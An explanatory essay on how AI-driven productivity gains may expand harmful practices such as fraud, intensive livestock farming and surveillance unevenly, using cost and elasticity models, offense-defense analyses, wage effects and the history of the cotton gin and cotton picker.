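# Which harmful practices gain most when AI boosts productivity across an economy

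## What makes a practice harmful, and how can productivity favour it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) lowers the cost of many kinds of work, including some that does harm. An AI system that answers a company's customers can also hold the conversations of a scam, since both jobs consist of reading a message, working out what the other person wants and writing a reply. But it cannot grow animal feed. Cheaper AI can therefore remove much of the cost of one harmful business, such as running scams, and very little of the cost of another, such as animal farming. Differential amplification is the tendency of a general rise in productivity to expand some practices much more than others.

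Economists call a technology general-purpose when it reaches most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) puts AI in this class, and cites an estimate that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are suited to at least a tenth of the tasks in about 80 per cent of jobs. It also lists factors that will determine the size of AI's effect on productivity, including the share of the economy where the technology applies, the gain in each application, the remaining bottlenecks and the time adoption takes. These four factors do not depend on whether the work is useful, so a fraud operation that involves a lot of typing stands to gain for the same reasons as an insurer.

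### The basic terms

Productivity is the amount of output per unit of input. A helpline worker who settles ten queries an hour instead of five has doubled their productivity. The purpose of the output doesn't affect the measure, so a scammer who holds twice as many conversations an hour is also twice as productive in this narrow sense.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and seller and is not included in the price, such as the smell of a pig farm reaching neighbours who bought no pork. A harmful practice is an activity that imposes substantial costs on people or animals who did not agree to bear them, even if it is legal or useful. Burning coal for electricity meets this definition, but a boxing match does not, because the boxers accept the injuries. A harmful practice may still do more good than harm overall.

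Harmful practices and externalities overlap, but they are not the same. Someone who pays for a fake investment is a party to the deal, so their loss is not strictly an externality. The fraud is still a harmful practice, because the victim agreed to an investment that does not exist and never agreed to the loss.

Three more terms help to explain growth (the numbers are illustrative). The replaceable labour share is the fraction of a practice's total cost that pays for work AI can do. If a call centre spends $70 of every $100 on conversations that AI could hold, the share is 70 per cent. A binding constraint is the input or condition that currently limits how much of a practice takes place. A farm whose permit allows 1,000 pigs can't keep more, however cheap its bookkeeping becomes. Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity of something rises when its cost or price falls by one per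 cent. If a 10 per cent cut in the price of chicken raises sales by 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. Growth is then roughly the percentage fall in cost multiplied by the elasticity, unless another constraint binds first.

### Three kinds of harmful practice

Intensive livestock farming, fraud and surveillance all fit the definition, but people judge them by different standards and restrain them by different means.

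Intensive livestock farming is a legal industry that keeps large numbers of animals in close confinement to produce meat, milk and eggs cheaply. It harms the animals, people who live near the manure, and the wider public through greenhouse gases and antibiotic resistance. It also has large benefits, providing affordable protein and a living for farmers and processing workers. Many farmers, industry bodies and consumers reject the label "harmful". Some of them think animals' interests matter little compared with human ones. Others accept that animal suffering matters but argue that a well-run shed protects animals from weather, predators and disease. The dispute is therefore partly moral and partly factual. The pollution remains a problem even for someone who gives animals' interests no weight. Almost nobody in government proposes abolishing the industry, so the practical debate is about how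 much of it there should be and under what conditions. Welfare rules, permits, taxes and buyers' choices can influence both.

Fraud is an illegal transfer that benefits the people who run it. Hardly anyone disputes that it is harmful, though people can disagree about where hard selling ends and deception begins. Besides moving wealth from victim to fraudster, it uses up real resources: the fraudster's working hours, the bank's checks and the time honest firms spend proving that they are honest. It also causes the victim distress. The right amount of fraud is as close to none as enforcement can reasonably get. Criminal law, police, banks and the public's wariness all restrain it.

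Surveillance, the third kind, is an exercise of power, and the same equipment can be used to improve public services or to repress people. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) describes both uses. Dozens of countries have installed "smart city" systems, which combine cameras with software that directs public services. Real-time monitoring can shorten commutes, cut vehicle emissions and let ambulances through faster. But earlier research cited in the paper found that Chinese police buy surveillance AI and cameras after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases make later unrest less likely. Weak democracies and autocracies also import such systems from China in years when they face unrest at home. Whether a fall in unrest is a benefit depends on what kind of unrest it was. A shopkeeper may be glad of fewer riots, but a citizen who no longer dares to join a peaceful march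 is worse off, and price and crime statistics don't measure that loss.

Governments and police forces that buy these systems generally defend them as tools for safety and good administration. Civil liberties groups and many residents disagree, and in 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. Beraja and Yuchtman conclude that the effect on welfare depends fundamentally on the aims of whoever controls the state. This makes surveillance hard to restrict, because the body that would set the limits is often the one carrying it out.

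Workplace monitoring raises a similar dispute on a smaller scale. Amazon has used a system that tracks warehouse workers' productivity and can dismiss them automatically. Research links constant monitoring to stress, anxiety and feeling distrusted, but the same kind of data could show an employer what is making staff unhappy.

### Labour cost as an unplanned restraint

When a practice is neither illegal nor taxed, wages often limit how much of it happens. People tend to carry on an activity until one more unit would cost more than it brings in, and when every unit takes hours of human attention, wages largely determine where that point lies. Watching one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time staff, not counting the time spent writing reports. A police force can do this to a few suspects but not to a whole city, even in a country where no court would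 object.

Laws that are rarely enforced leave much the same gap. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a relationship with the victim by text over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Someone has to type all the messages, including those to people who never send money. If the organisers have little to fear from the police, the cost of this labour may limit them more than the law does.

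Clerks and typists are expensive because they have other ways to earn a living, and their wages limit harmful practices only as a by-product. Wages are a crude restraint because they follow the labour market, whereas a corrective tax (a charge equal to the external harm of one more unit) is larger for practices that do more damage. If two practices do equal harm, but one relies on labour and the other on land and machinery, high wages hold back mainly the first. High wages also hold back many useful services, such as legal advice for tenants or a nurse's phone call after an operation. Cheaper labour is a gain there, and a fair account of AI's effects has to include it.

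Earlier computing left much of the restraint in place. Software could store and sort files on people, but talking to them and watching them still took staff. According to the National Academies, the information sector had the strongest productivity performance in the United States from 2005 to 2019, while health care, food service, transport, construction and government services lagged behind the average. Productivity growth in other industries may even have strengthened the restraint, because it can raise wages across the economy and make an hour of conversation more expensive, as long as it still takes a person an hour. AI that can hold the conversation itself removes the need to pay for that person's time.

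Workers can also restrain a harmful operation by refusing to take part, leaking information, striking or testifying. The more workers it needs, the more potential witnesses it has. Replacing them with software removes this check as well as the wage bill.

Labour is not always the limit on a harmful practice. A fraudster who can talk to targets for free still earns nothing if the banks stop every payment, and a farm that already spends most of its money on feed will not double in size because its office work costs less.

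### How much paid work AI can now do

How far the restraint has weakened depends on how much work AI can do to a standard that somebody would pay for. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests this on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, receives the same brief and files as the professional did. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

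In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5 per cent. Within a year, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for that model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

That does not mean AI can do 41 per cent of all jobs, since the index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour and any project that needs interaction with other people. The index therefore does not measure conversation, which is the main work of both a helpline and a romance-baiting scam.

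The standard is also stricter than many harmful practices require. A client rejects a freelancer's flawed floor plan, but a scammer loses very little when a message fails to convince, and when a camera system flags the wrong person, that person bears most of the harm. Where the people using AI can tolerate such errors, the automation rate probably understates how much of the work AI can replace.

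An AI that can do a job may still cost more than a person. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and about one attempt in six succeeded. If every attempt had used its full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average human fee. This is an upper limit, because the testers wanted to see the best the models could manage and were not trying to economise. The cost can also fall quickly. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget comes to about $360 per acceptable result. Token prices are falling too, with Anthropic charging less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

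Estimating a practice's replaceable labour share requires knowing what people do as well as how many hours they work. The Center for AI Safety found that the models it tested did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

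Whole jobs are proving harder to replace than single projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI models regular work from the research organisation Epoch AI, where the three work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, which included Fable 5.2, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye also observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. But an operator who wants to cut costs may not need to replace a worker completely. If software does two-thirds of the work and a person corrects the rest, the wage bill can still fall a long way.

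AI has made less progress with physical work. The National Academies noted in 2025 that robots' fine motor skills had advanced much more slowly than generative AI, which produces text and images. Driving is a partial exception, since self-driving taxis carry paying passengers in some American cities. The gap in robotics has narrowed since 2025. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that robots under the model's control solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On a test with a simulated two-arm robot, the model outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Repairing a feed line in a shed full of chickens is still much harder than unscrewing a bottle cap. And a farm that grew its animal feed without human workers would still pay for land, water, fertiliser and machinery.

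## What decides how much a practice grows when AI cuts its costs?

A first estimate of a practice's growth uses the replaceable labour share, the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of that labour, and the elasticity. The model below comes from textbook demand theory, not a published forecast, and its numbers are illustrative. It starts with cost alone, then adds other limits, break-even thresholds and opponents' reactions.

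### From cheaper labour to a larger quantity

If replaceable labour makes up a share s of unit cost and AI cuts that part by a fraction d, unit cost falls by a fraction s × d, provided other costs stay the same. For example, a telesales firm might spend $100 to supply a client company with a batch of calls, including $70 for the conversations. If AI can hold those conversations for $14, then s is 0.7, d is 0.8 and the firm saves $56, or 56%. The $14 has to cover failed attempts and the staff who correct errors, so d is usually smaller than the price of the AI alone would suggest.

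*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the productivity gain for a whole economy in the same way, by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. An average is good enough for forecasting GDP but is a poor guide to any particular practice, because s may be 5 per cent in one business and 70 per cent in another.

To get from cost to quantity, the rough rule of multiplying the percentage fall in cost by the elasticity works for small changes. For a large fall, the elasticity applies to each small step in turn, and the steps compound. If E is the elasticity and stays constant, the cost cut multiplies quantity by:

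(1 − s × d)^(−E)

A farm that spends most of its money on feed might have an s of 0.05 and an E of 0.7. An 80 per cent cut in its replaceable labour cost lowers unit cost by 4 per cent, and quantity rises by about 3 per cent. For the telesales firm, with an s of 0.7 and an E of 1.5, the same cut lowers unit cost by 56 per cent, and quantity rises to about 3.4 times its original level. Under the rough rule, it would have risen to only 1.84 times that level.

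The farm and the firm differ in both labour share and elasticity. We can separate the two effects by combining the farm's labour share with the firm's elasticity, and the firm's labour share with the farm's elasticity, while keeping d at 0.8.

| Replaceable labour share | Elasticity | Change in quantity | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | +3% | −1% |
| 5% | 1.5 | +6% | +2% |
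| 70% | 0.7 | +78% | −22% |
| 70% | 1.5 | +243% | +51% |

The labour share matters more than the elasticity in this example. Raising only the elasticity increases growth from 3 to 6 per cent, whereas raising only the labour share increases it to 78 per cent. If AI did all the replaceable work for free, the farm would still grow by less than 4 per cent, while the telesales firm would grow about sixfold. For the telesales firm, the last fifth of the labour saving would add more calls than the first four-fifths did.

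Share of GDP is a poor way to track harm, because spending on a practice can fall while the practice grows. Total spending is price times quantity, so when the price falls, spending rises only if the elasticity is above one. The farm's customers spend about 1 per cent less while buying 3 per cent more. If the rest of the economy is growing, the farm's share of GDP shrinks even though it raises more animals, and the harm grows with their number unless conditions improve. The effect is much larger in the third row, where quantity rises by 78 per cent and spending falls by 22 per cent.

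Rebound is the extra use that follows when greater efficiency makes something cheaper. If total use of the saved input rises, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. At the telesales firm, the saved input is staff time. Suppose the AI itself costs almost nothing, so that an 80 per cent cut in labour cost means 80 per cent fewer staff hours per call. The firm makes 3.43 times as many calls, so total staff hours come to 0.2 times 3.43, or 69 per cent of the old level. Rebound has cancelled about three-fifths of the saving. For total hours to rise, the elasticity would have to be about 2.

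The formula is least reliable for large cost cuts. Researchers often have to estimate elasticities from modest price changes, and buyers may respond differently when a price falls by more than half. The formula also assumes that competition makes producers pass savings on to buyers, and that incomes stay constant, although a general rise in productivity makes people richer. If incomes rose by 10 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra income raised demand for the farm's product by 0.5 per cent, higher incomes alone would increase sales by about 5 per cent, more than the increase from cheaper labour.

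A public agency has no customers, but a fixed budget has the same effect as a price elasticity of demand of exactly one. When each unit costs 56 per cent less, the agency can afford 2.3 times as many.

### Limits other than cost

The formula gives the quantity people would want at the new cost, but a constraint can stop growth before it reaches that quantity. Suppose the telesales firm's licence allows only 50 per cent more calls than it makes now. A labour saving of about a third takes the firm to that limit, and further improvements in AI add no calls. Fraudsters can likewise run short of ways to cash out stolen money.

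At the licence limit, clients would pay about $76 for a batch of calls that costs $44 to supply, so the firm keeps the $32 difference. It would also earn roughly $32 on each additional batch if it could get the limit raised a little, and it can afford to spend some of that on lawyers, lobbying or bribes. Before AI, competition had pushed the price down to cost, so a looser limit was worth nothing to the firm. Cheaper labour can therefore put pressure on a limit that used to look secure. Permit limits are more vulnerable to this than a shortage of land, which is hard to lobby away, because they hold only if the authority that sets them resists the pressure.

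### The break-even threshold

Some activities do not happen at all until their cost falls far enough. Suppose an attempt costs $4 and has a 1 per cent chance of bringing in $300. The expected return is $3, so each attempt loses $1 on average, and nobody who works this out will keep doing it. If the cost falls to $0.10, each attempt makes $2.90 on average. The break-even threshold, the cost per attempt below which the activity becomes profitable, is $3.

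The growth formula doesn't work in this case because it multiplies the existing quantity, which is zero. Past data would also give little warning. The cost could fall from $4 to $3.10 without anyone attempting the practice, and an observer might conclude that cheaper technology made no difference.

Real targets differ in how likely they are to yield money, so the growth is spread over a range of costs. At $4 an attempt, only people with at least a 1 in 75 chance of yielding $300 are worth approaching. At $0.10, a chance of 1 in 3,000 is enough. Most of the growth can then come from people nobody previously thought worth approaching.

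*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to cybercrime. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing the attack. Skilled preparation is expensive, so attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target, such as a bank, and using the same crude attack on millions of people. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attacking users of obscure software therefore did not pay, which gave them some protection. Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models weaken this protection by making it cheap to give each target individual attention.

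Their argument doesn't require AI to outperform expert criminals. An attacker whose model fails in a tenth of attempts loses only about a tenth of the value. In May 2025 some of the attacks they studied were still too expensive to carry out widely, but they found that one small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price. A price drop that large is more than enough to cross the threshold in the $4 example.

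Useful activities have cost thresholds too. A tenant won't pay a lawyer $400 to recover a $200 deposit, but might pay $20 for a service that does the same work.

### When opponents have the same tools

The 1 per cent success rate in the example will not stay fixed. As attempts multiply, people become more suspicious and institutions improve their checks, often with the same AI the attackers use.

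In the simplest contest model, the attacker's chance of success is the attacker's effort divided by the total effort on both sides. If the attacker puts in one unit and the defender three, the chance is 25 per cent. If AI makes both sides five times as effective, the chance stays at 25 per cent. If the attacker becomes five times as effective and the defender only twice, it rises to 5 out of 11, or about 45 per cent. In this model, AI's effect on the attacker's chance depends on which side adopts AI faster and has more work that AI can do.

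Even if attackers and defenders improve equally, harm can still grow, because the same success rate applies to more attempts. Cheaper attempts also mean that defenders must block a larger share of them to make them unprofitable. In the $300 example, if each attempt cost $2, a defender could remove the profit by blocking a third of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. At $0.10 per attempt, the defender would have to block about 97 per cent of them.

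However, the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's may not be all that matters. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their investment together, and finds that this often helps the attacker first and the defender later. In one of its models, both sides search at random for undiscovered software flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, and the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D) / N usable flaws.

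Suppose there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender always put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the expected number rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. Small armies leave gaps along a border, and an attacker can concentrate its troops at one of them. With enough troops on both sides, the defender can cover the whole line. The defender gains this advantage as both armies grow only if fully protecting a point defeats an attack there and there are few enough points to protect them all.

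Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile. If every missile that gets past strikes its target, ten missiles produce five hits on average, and a hundred produce fifty. Larger arsenals on both sides therefore mean more damage. The defender can't prevent this by packing interceptors into a solid wall, because they would get in one another's way.

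Fraud seems to partly fit both patterns. A filter that misses a fixed fraction of scam messages resembles the missile case, since more messages get through when more are sent. The routes by which money leaves a bank are more like the ten software flaws, because they are limited in number and a well-resourced bank could in principle watch them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that rely on deceiving people to future research, so this comparison goes beyond their results. If it is right, banks would do better to put extra effort into payment checks than into message filters.

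They also consider AI that searches for software flaws automatically. In their model, more searching helps attackers at first. But automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders, who can fix whatever both sides find. In the long run, defenders win if they can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) takes a more relaxed view of technology in general, because long-run figures for deaths in conflict show no clear trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability but objects that conflict deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. This objection is strong, because two countries that can easily destroy each other may both hold back out of fear, so that few people die even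 though attack is easy.

A stable balance between attackers and defenders can still be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must then spend heavily on deterrence and any war is large. The model only partly applies to fraud, because a bank cannot deter an anonymous fraudster by threatening to retaliate. But defense still has costs, since a bank that doubles its spending on fraud checks just to keep losses level makes its customers poorer.

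All these models also assume an opponent who can respond. When the side that suffers the harm cannot invest in defence, cheaper technology for everyone mostly helps the side that does the harm. A bank has a security budget and a reason to use it, whereas a hen depends on regulators, campaigners and buyers to act for it. People under surveillance may have lawyers and a free press, or they may live in a country where organising against the cameras is dangerous.

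### When cheaper production lowers total welfare

Buyers gain from lower prices, so a harmful practice can grow without making things worse overall. For a competitive market with no corrective tax, a short calculation compares the buyers' gain with the added harm.

Let P be the price, which competition keeps equal to unit cost, and let h be the external harm of one unit in dollars. Suppose the cost, and with it the price, falls by 1 per cent. Buyers save 1 per cent of P on every unit they already buy. They also buy E per cent more, but these additional units bring them almost no net gain, because they go to people who value them at only about what they cost. Each additional unit does harm h to someone else. For every 100 units sold before, buyers therefore gain an amount equal to P and other people or animals lose E times h. Cheaper production lowers total welfare only if

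E × (h / P) > 1

The term h / P is the external harm per dollar of price. The test multiplies it by the elasticity because the added harm comes only from the extra units, while the saving applies to every unit already being bought.

Suppose a product sells for $10, causes $4 of external harm per unit and has an elasticity of 0.7. The test gives 0.7 times 0.4, or 0.28, so cheaper production raises welfare. If 1,000 units are sold and the price falls by 1 per cent, buyers save $100. They also buy seven more units, which cause $28 of harm, so society is $72 better off.

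Now suppose the harm is $9 per unit and the elasticity is 1.5, so the test gives 1.35. Buyers again save $100, but they buy 15 more units, which cause $135 of harm, so society loses $35 on net.

Cutting the price of a harmful practice may do more good than harm today but not after a few years of cheaper AI, because the price falls while the harm per unit stays the same. Once the price reaches E times h, any further cut does more harm than good. For the product that does $4 of harm, that price is $2.80. This matters most for practices with a high replaceable labour share, since AI can cut their prices furthest.

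A practice can pass the test and still be too large. Suppose a unit sells for $10 and does $20 of harm, but the elasticity is only 0.3. The result is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a lower price still raises welfare, because existing buyers save money and hardly buy any more. Society would still be better off if people bought fewer units. A corrective tax of $20 per unit would add the harm to the price, so nobody would buy a unit worth less to them than its full cost, and cheaper production would be a gain.

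People who disagree about how much animals' interests matter will put different values on h, the harm per dollar of sales, for poultry farming. With an elasticity of 0.7, cheaper production lowers welfare only if h exceeds about $1.43, so their disagreement affects the test's result only if their values fall on opposite sides of that figure.

The test does not apply to fraud. It counts lower costs as a gain to willing buyers, but in a fraud the saving goes to the offender, whose gain economists normally do not count as a benefit. Even if they did, the victim's equal loss would cancel it, leaving the distress and the cost of everyone's precautions as net losses. Cheaper fraud therefore lowers welfare whenever it leads to more fraud, whatever the elasticity. The test does not fit state surveillance either, because the government is the buyer and no market price reflects what the people being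 watched would pay to avoid it.

### Effects through wages

AI can also change the size of a harmful practice without doing any of its work, by changing what people could earn elsewhere. *Entrepreneurship* (Baumol 1990), the classic statement of this idea, argues that ambitious people go wherever the rewards are, including into crime and the pursuit of legal privileges. On this view, societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people find worthwhile. In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, while industry and trade carried a stigma and fell largely to former slaves. Baumol thinks this helps explain why the Romans made so little practical use of the technology they had, though he offers his historical cases as suggestive rather than as proof.

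*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models a whole economy with two industries, one that relies heavily on capital, such as machinery, and one that relies heavily on labour. Workers can take a job in either industry or live by appropriation, which ranges from stealing car stereos to joining a guerrilla army. They move between jobs and appropriation until an hour of each pays the same.

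Suppose a new technology makes the capital-intensive industry more productive. That industry expands and draws workers and machinery away from the labour-intensive one. The shrinking industry releases more workers per machine than the growing one needs, so wages fall and the return on capital rises. Theft then pays better relative to work, and more people turn to it. This can happen even if the technology doesn't directly replace workers.

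The size of the effect depends on the numbers assumed. In one of the paper's examples, an economy has 100 units of capital and 100 of labour, and x units of labour put into appropriation take a fraction x / (150 + x) of all income. In the model's solution for that example, 10 units of labour go into appropriation when a unit of capital earns 0.6 times as much as a unit of labour, and 30 do when it earns 0.8 times as much.

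The damage can outweigh the original gain. In another of their examples, a 5 per cent improvement in the capital-intensive industry increases total output. Larger improvements start to reduce it because so many people leave productive work, and eventually both workers and owners of capital are worse off than before. The main result still holds if the government adjusts its spending on law enforcement. By contrast, progress in the labour-intensive industry raises wages and draws people out of appropriation.

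Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested these predictions on the civil war in Colombia. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow and oil takes little to extract, so a higher coffee price should reduce violence and a higher oil price should increase it. They had records of attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When world prices moved, they compared how violence changed in municipalities that produced a lot of the commodity with how it changed in those that produced little or none. This removes the effects of fixed differences between municipalities, such as mountainous terrain, and of national events that affected them all equally.

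Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. This led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more war deaths in the average coffee municipality, compared with places that grew no coffee. Wages and working hours also fell further where farmers grew more coffee, as the theory predicts. Oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14 per cent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality. Oil revenue also gave armed groups more to take from local government, and kidnappings of politicians and community leaders rose.

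Satellite images showed no shift towards coca, the raw material of cocaine, in the coffee areas. This is evidence against the rival explanation that ruined coffee growers switched to coca and the drug trade brought the violence. The pattern also held beyond the two main exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco were associated with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold with more.

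The direction of these effects is better established than their size. An earlier version, Dube and Vargas (2009), estimated the four increases from the coffee shock at only 4, 7, 8 and 6 per cent. Colombia was also an unusually direct test of the wage effect, because its armed groups recruited rural workers and the paramilitaries reportedly paid regular wages above the legal minimum.

AI could push wages in either direction. If it takes over office work and displaced workers cannot find jobs at similar pay, harmful operations that still need staff will find it easier to recruit. If it makes most workers more productive and raises their pay, recruitment becomes harder. Both effects depend on the operation needing people. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show, in the general version of their model, that a boom in capital-intensive industry increases appropriation only if appropriation uses more labour relative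 to capital than the economy as a whole. A scam that once employed a hundred typists met that condition, but one that runs mostly on software may not. Its few remaining staff could then leave for better-paid honest work without reducing the number of people it defrauds.

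## What did earlier machines do to slavery and to livestock farming?

A machine that takes over one step of a production process can raise or lower the demand for labour in the other steps. In the American cotton industry, the cotton gin took over cleaning, which increased the demand for enslaved people to pick cotton. The mechanical cotton picker, which arrived a century and a half later, replaced the pickers. In chicken and pig farming, machines replaced most of the farmer's work but could not replace the animals.

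### The cotton gin

Cotton fibre has to be separated from its seeds before it can be spun. Sea Island cotton has smooth seeds that come away easily, but in the United States it grew mainly along the south-eastern coast. Upland cotton grew across much of the South, but its fuzzy seeds clung to the fibre. Older gins squeezed the seeds out between two rollers. In 1793 Eli Whitney designed a gin whose wire teeth pulled the fibre through narrow slits and left the seeds behind. He estimated that it multiplied a worker's output by fifty. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, an essay that rejects the claim in its title, calls this an exaggeration but says that even a tenth of that gain would have mattered.

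The cotton gin did not speed up picking. People still had to plant, weed and harvest the cotton for each extra bale by hand, and by the 1850s slave plantations grew about 95 per cent of the crop.

| Year | Cotton output (bales) | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,135 | 697,621 |
| 1820 | 334,378 | 1,538,022 |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | 3,953,760 |

The cotton figures come from Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* and UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)*, and the population figures come from the American Social History Project.

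Cotton output grew far faster than the enslaved population, partly because planters moved enslaved people into cotton from other crops and places. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) finds that cotton output rose sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860, while output per enslaved farm worker in the cotton counties rose about fourfold. These figures imply that about fifteen times as many enslaved people worked on farms in those counties in 1860 as in 1800.

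Congress ended the African slave trade in 1807, so planters could no longer legally import enslaved people to meet the demand for pickers. *Slavery*, by Engerman, Sutch and Wright, attributes almost all later growth in the enslaved population to births. The demand therefore raised the price of enslaved people and led slaveholders to move them west. Between 1810 and 1860, the number of people enslaved in Mississippi rose from 17,088 to 436,631, while the number in Virginia rose only from 392,516 to 490,865. Slaveholders forced about a million people to move west between 1790 and 1860. Recent estimates suggest that about half of these moves involved a sale and half the relocation of whole plantation groups.

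*Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) reports that the real price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9 per cent a year, even as the real price of cotton fell by 0.5 per cent a year. Because the supply of enslaved people was restricted, slaveholders collected the gain from higher productivity. The total market value of enslaved people rose from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion in 1860, so slaveholders had more to lose from emancipation with every decade. By the 1850s Texas, Mississippi and Georgia had banned owners from freeing any enslaved person, though fear of revolt after Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831 also motivated such laws.

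### How much of this was the gin's doing?

UNCG Libraries repeat the traditional account that slavery was dying out as the European market for tobacco declined, and that the cotton gin revived it. In PBS's *Douglas Egerton on cotton*, the historian Douglas Egerton calls this "a bit of a myth" because slavery was in no danger of collapse in 1793, but he accepts that cotton spread slavery across Mississippi and Alabama.

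Angela Lakwete's history of the gin questions whether cleaning cotton was much of a bottleneck. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, she argues that roller gins had kept up with the growth of the British textile industry. Commonplace adds that the United States was already Britain's largest cotton supplier by 1802, supposedly too early for Whitney's machine to have had much effect. That date is weak evidence, because other makers had rushed to copy the design and American output rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to 73,000 in 1800. Better evidence is that planters kept using roller gins into the 1820s and later, partly because Whitney's gin tore the fibres, so they evidently had a workable alternative.

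On this view, the main cause was demand from British mills, so different machines were responsible, but the mechanism was similar. British inventors had mechanised spinning and weaving, which free workers did, and this multiplied the demand for cotton, which enslaved people picked.

Olmstead and Rhode point to better seed as another cause. From the records of 142 plantations, with about 700,000 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved workers, they calculate that the average amount of cotton a person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of the increase to new varieties, many descended from seed that a Mississippi planter brought back from Mexico City in 1806.

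Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that the cotton boom did not require slavery. Farmers could grow cotton efficiently on any scale, and the early planters used enslaved workers because they already owned them. After emancipation, white farmers in the Piedmont, the hill country inland from the coast, became the biggest source of new cotton, and by the 1880s the Liverpool price had returned to its pre-war level. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, doubts that the slave South grew more cotton than free family farmers would have grown on the same land. If that is right, cheaper ginning and spinning made the cotton crop large, but whether the people picking it were free depended on the law.

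### The cotton picker

Early attempts to build a mechanical cotton harvester failed, and workers still picked almost all American cotton by hand in 1946. International Harvester began commercial production of a picking machine in April 1948. By then slavery had been illegal for more than eighty years, and the pickers were tenants, sharecroppers (who farmed someone else's land for a share of the crop) and hired workers, many of them Black Southerners living under segregation. The machine's effects are therefore direct evidence about badly paid field labour but only indirect evidence about slavery.

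Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, studied cotton harvesting in twelve US states from 1949 to 1964. In the western states in 1949, harvesting a pound of fibre cost 6.9 cents by machine and 13.1 cents by hand, and growers switched to machines quickly. In the Southeast it cost 11.1 cents by machine and 10.7 by hand, and growers kept picking by hand through most of the 1950s. Machines became consistently cheaper there only from 1961, and the Southeast then mechanised fast, much as one would expect if growers switch at a break-even point. Across the twelve states, the amount of cotton picked by hand fell by about 9 per cent a year.

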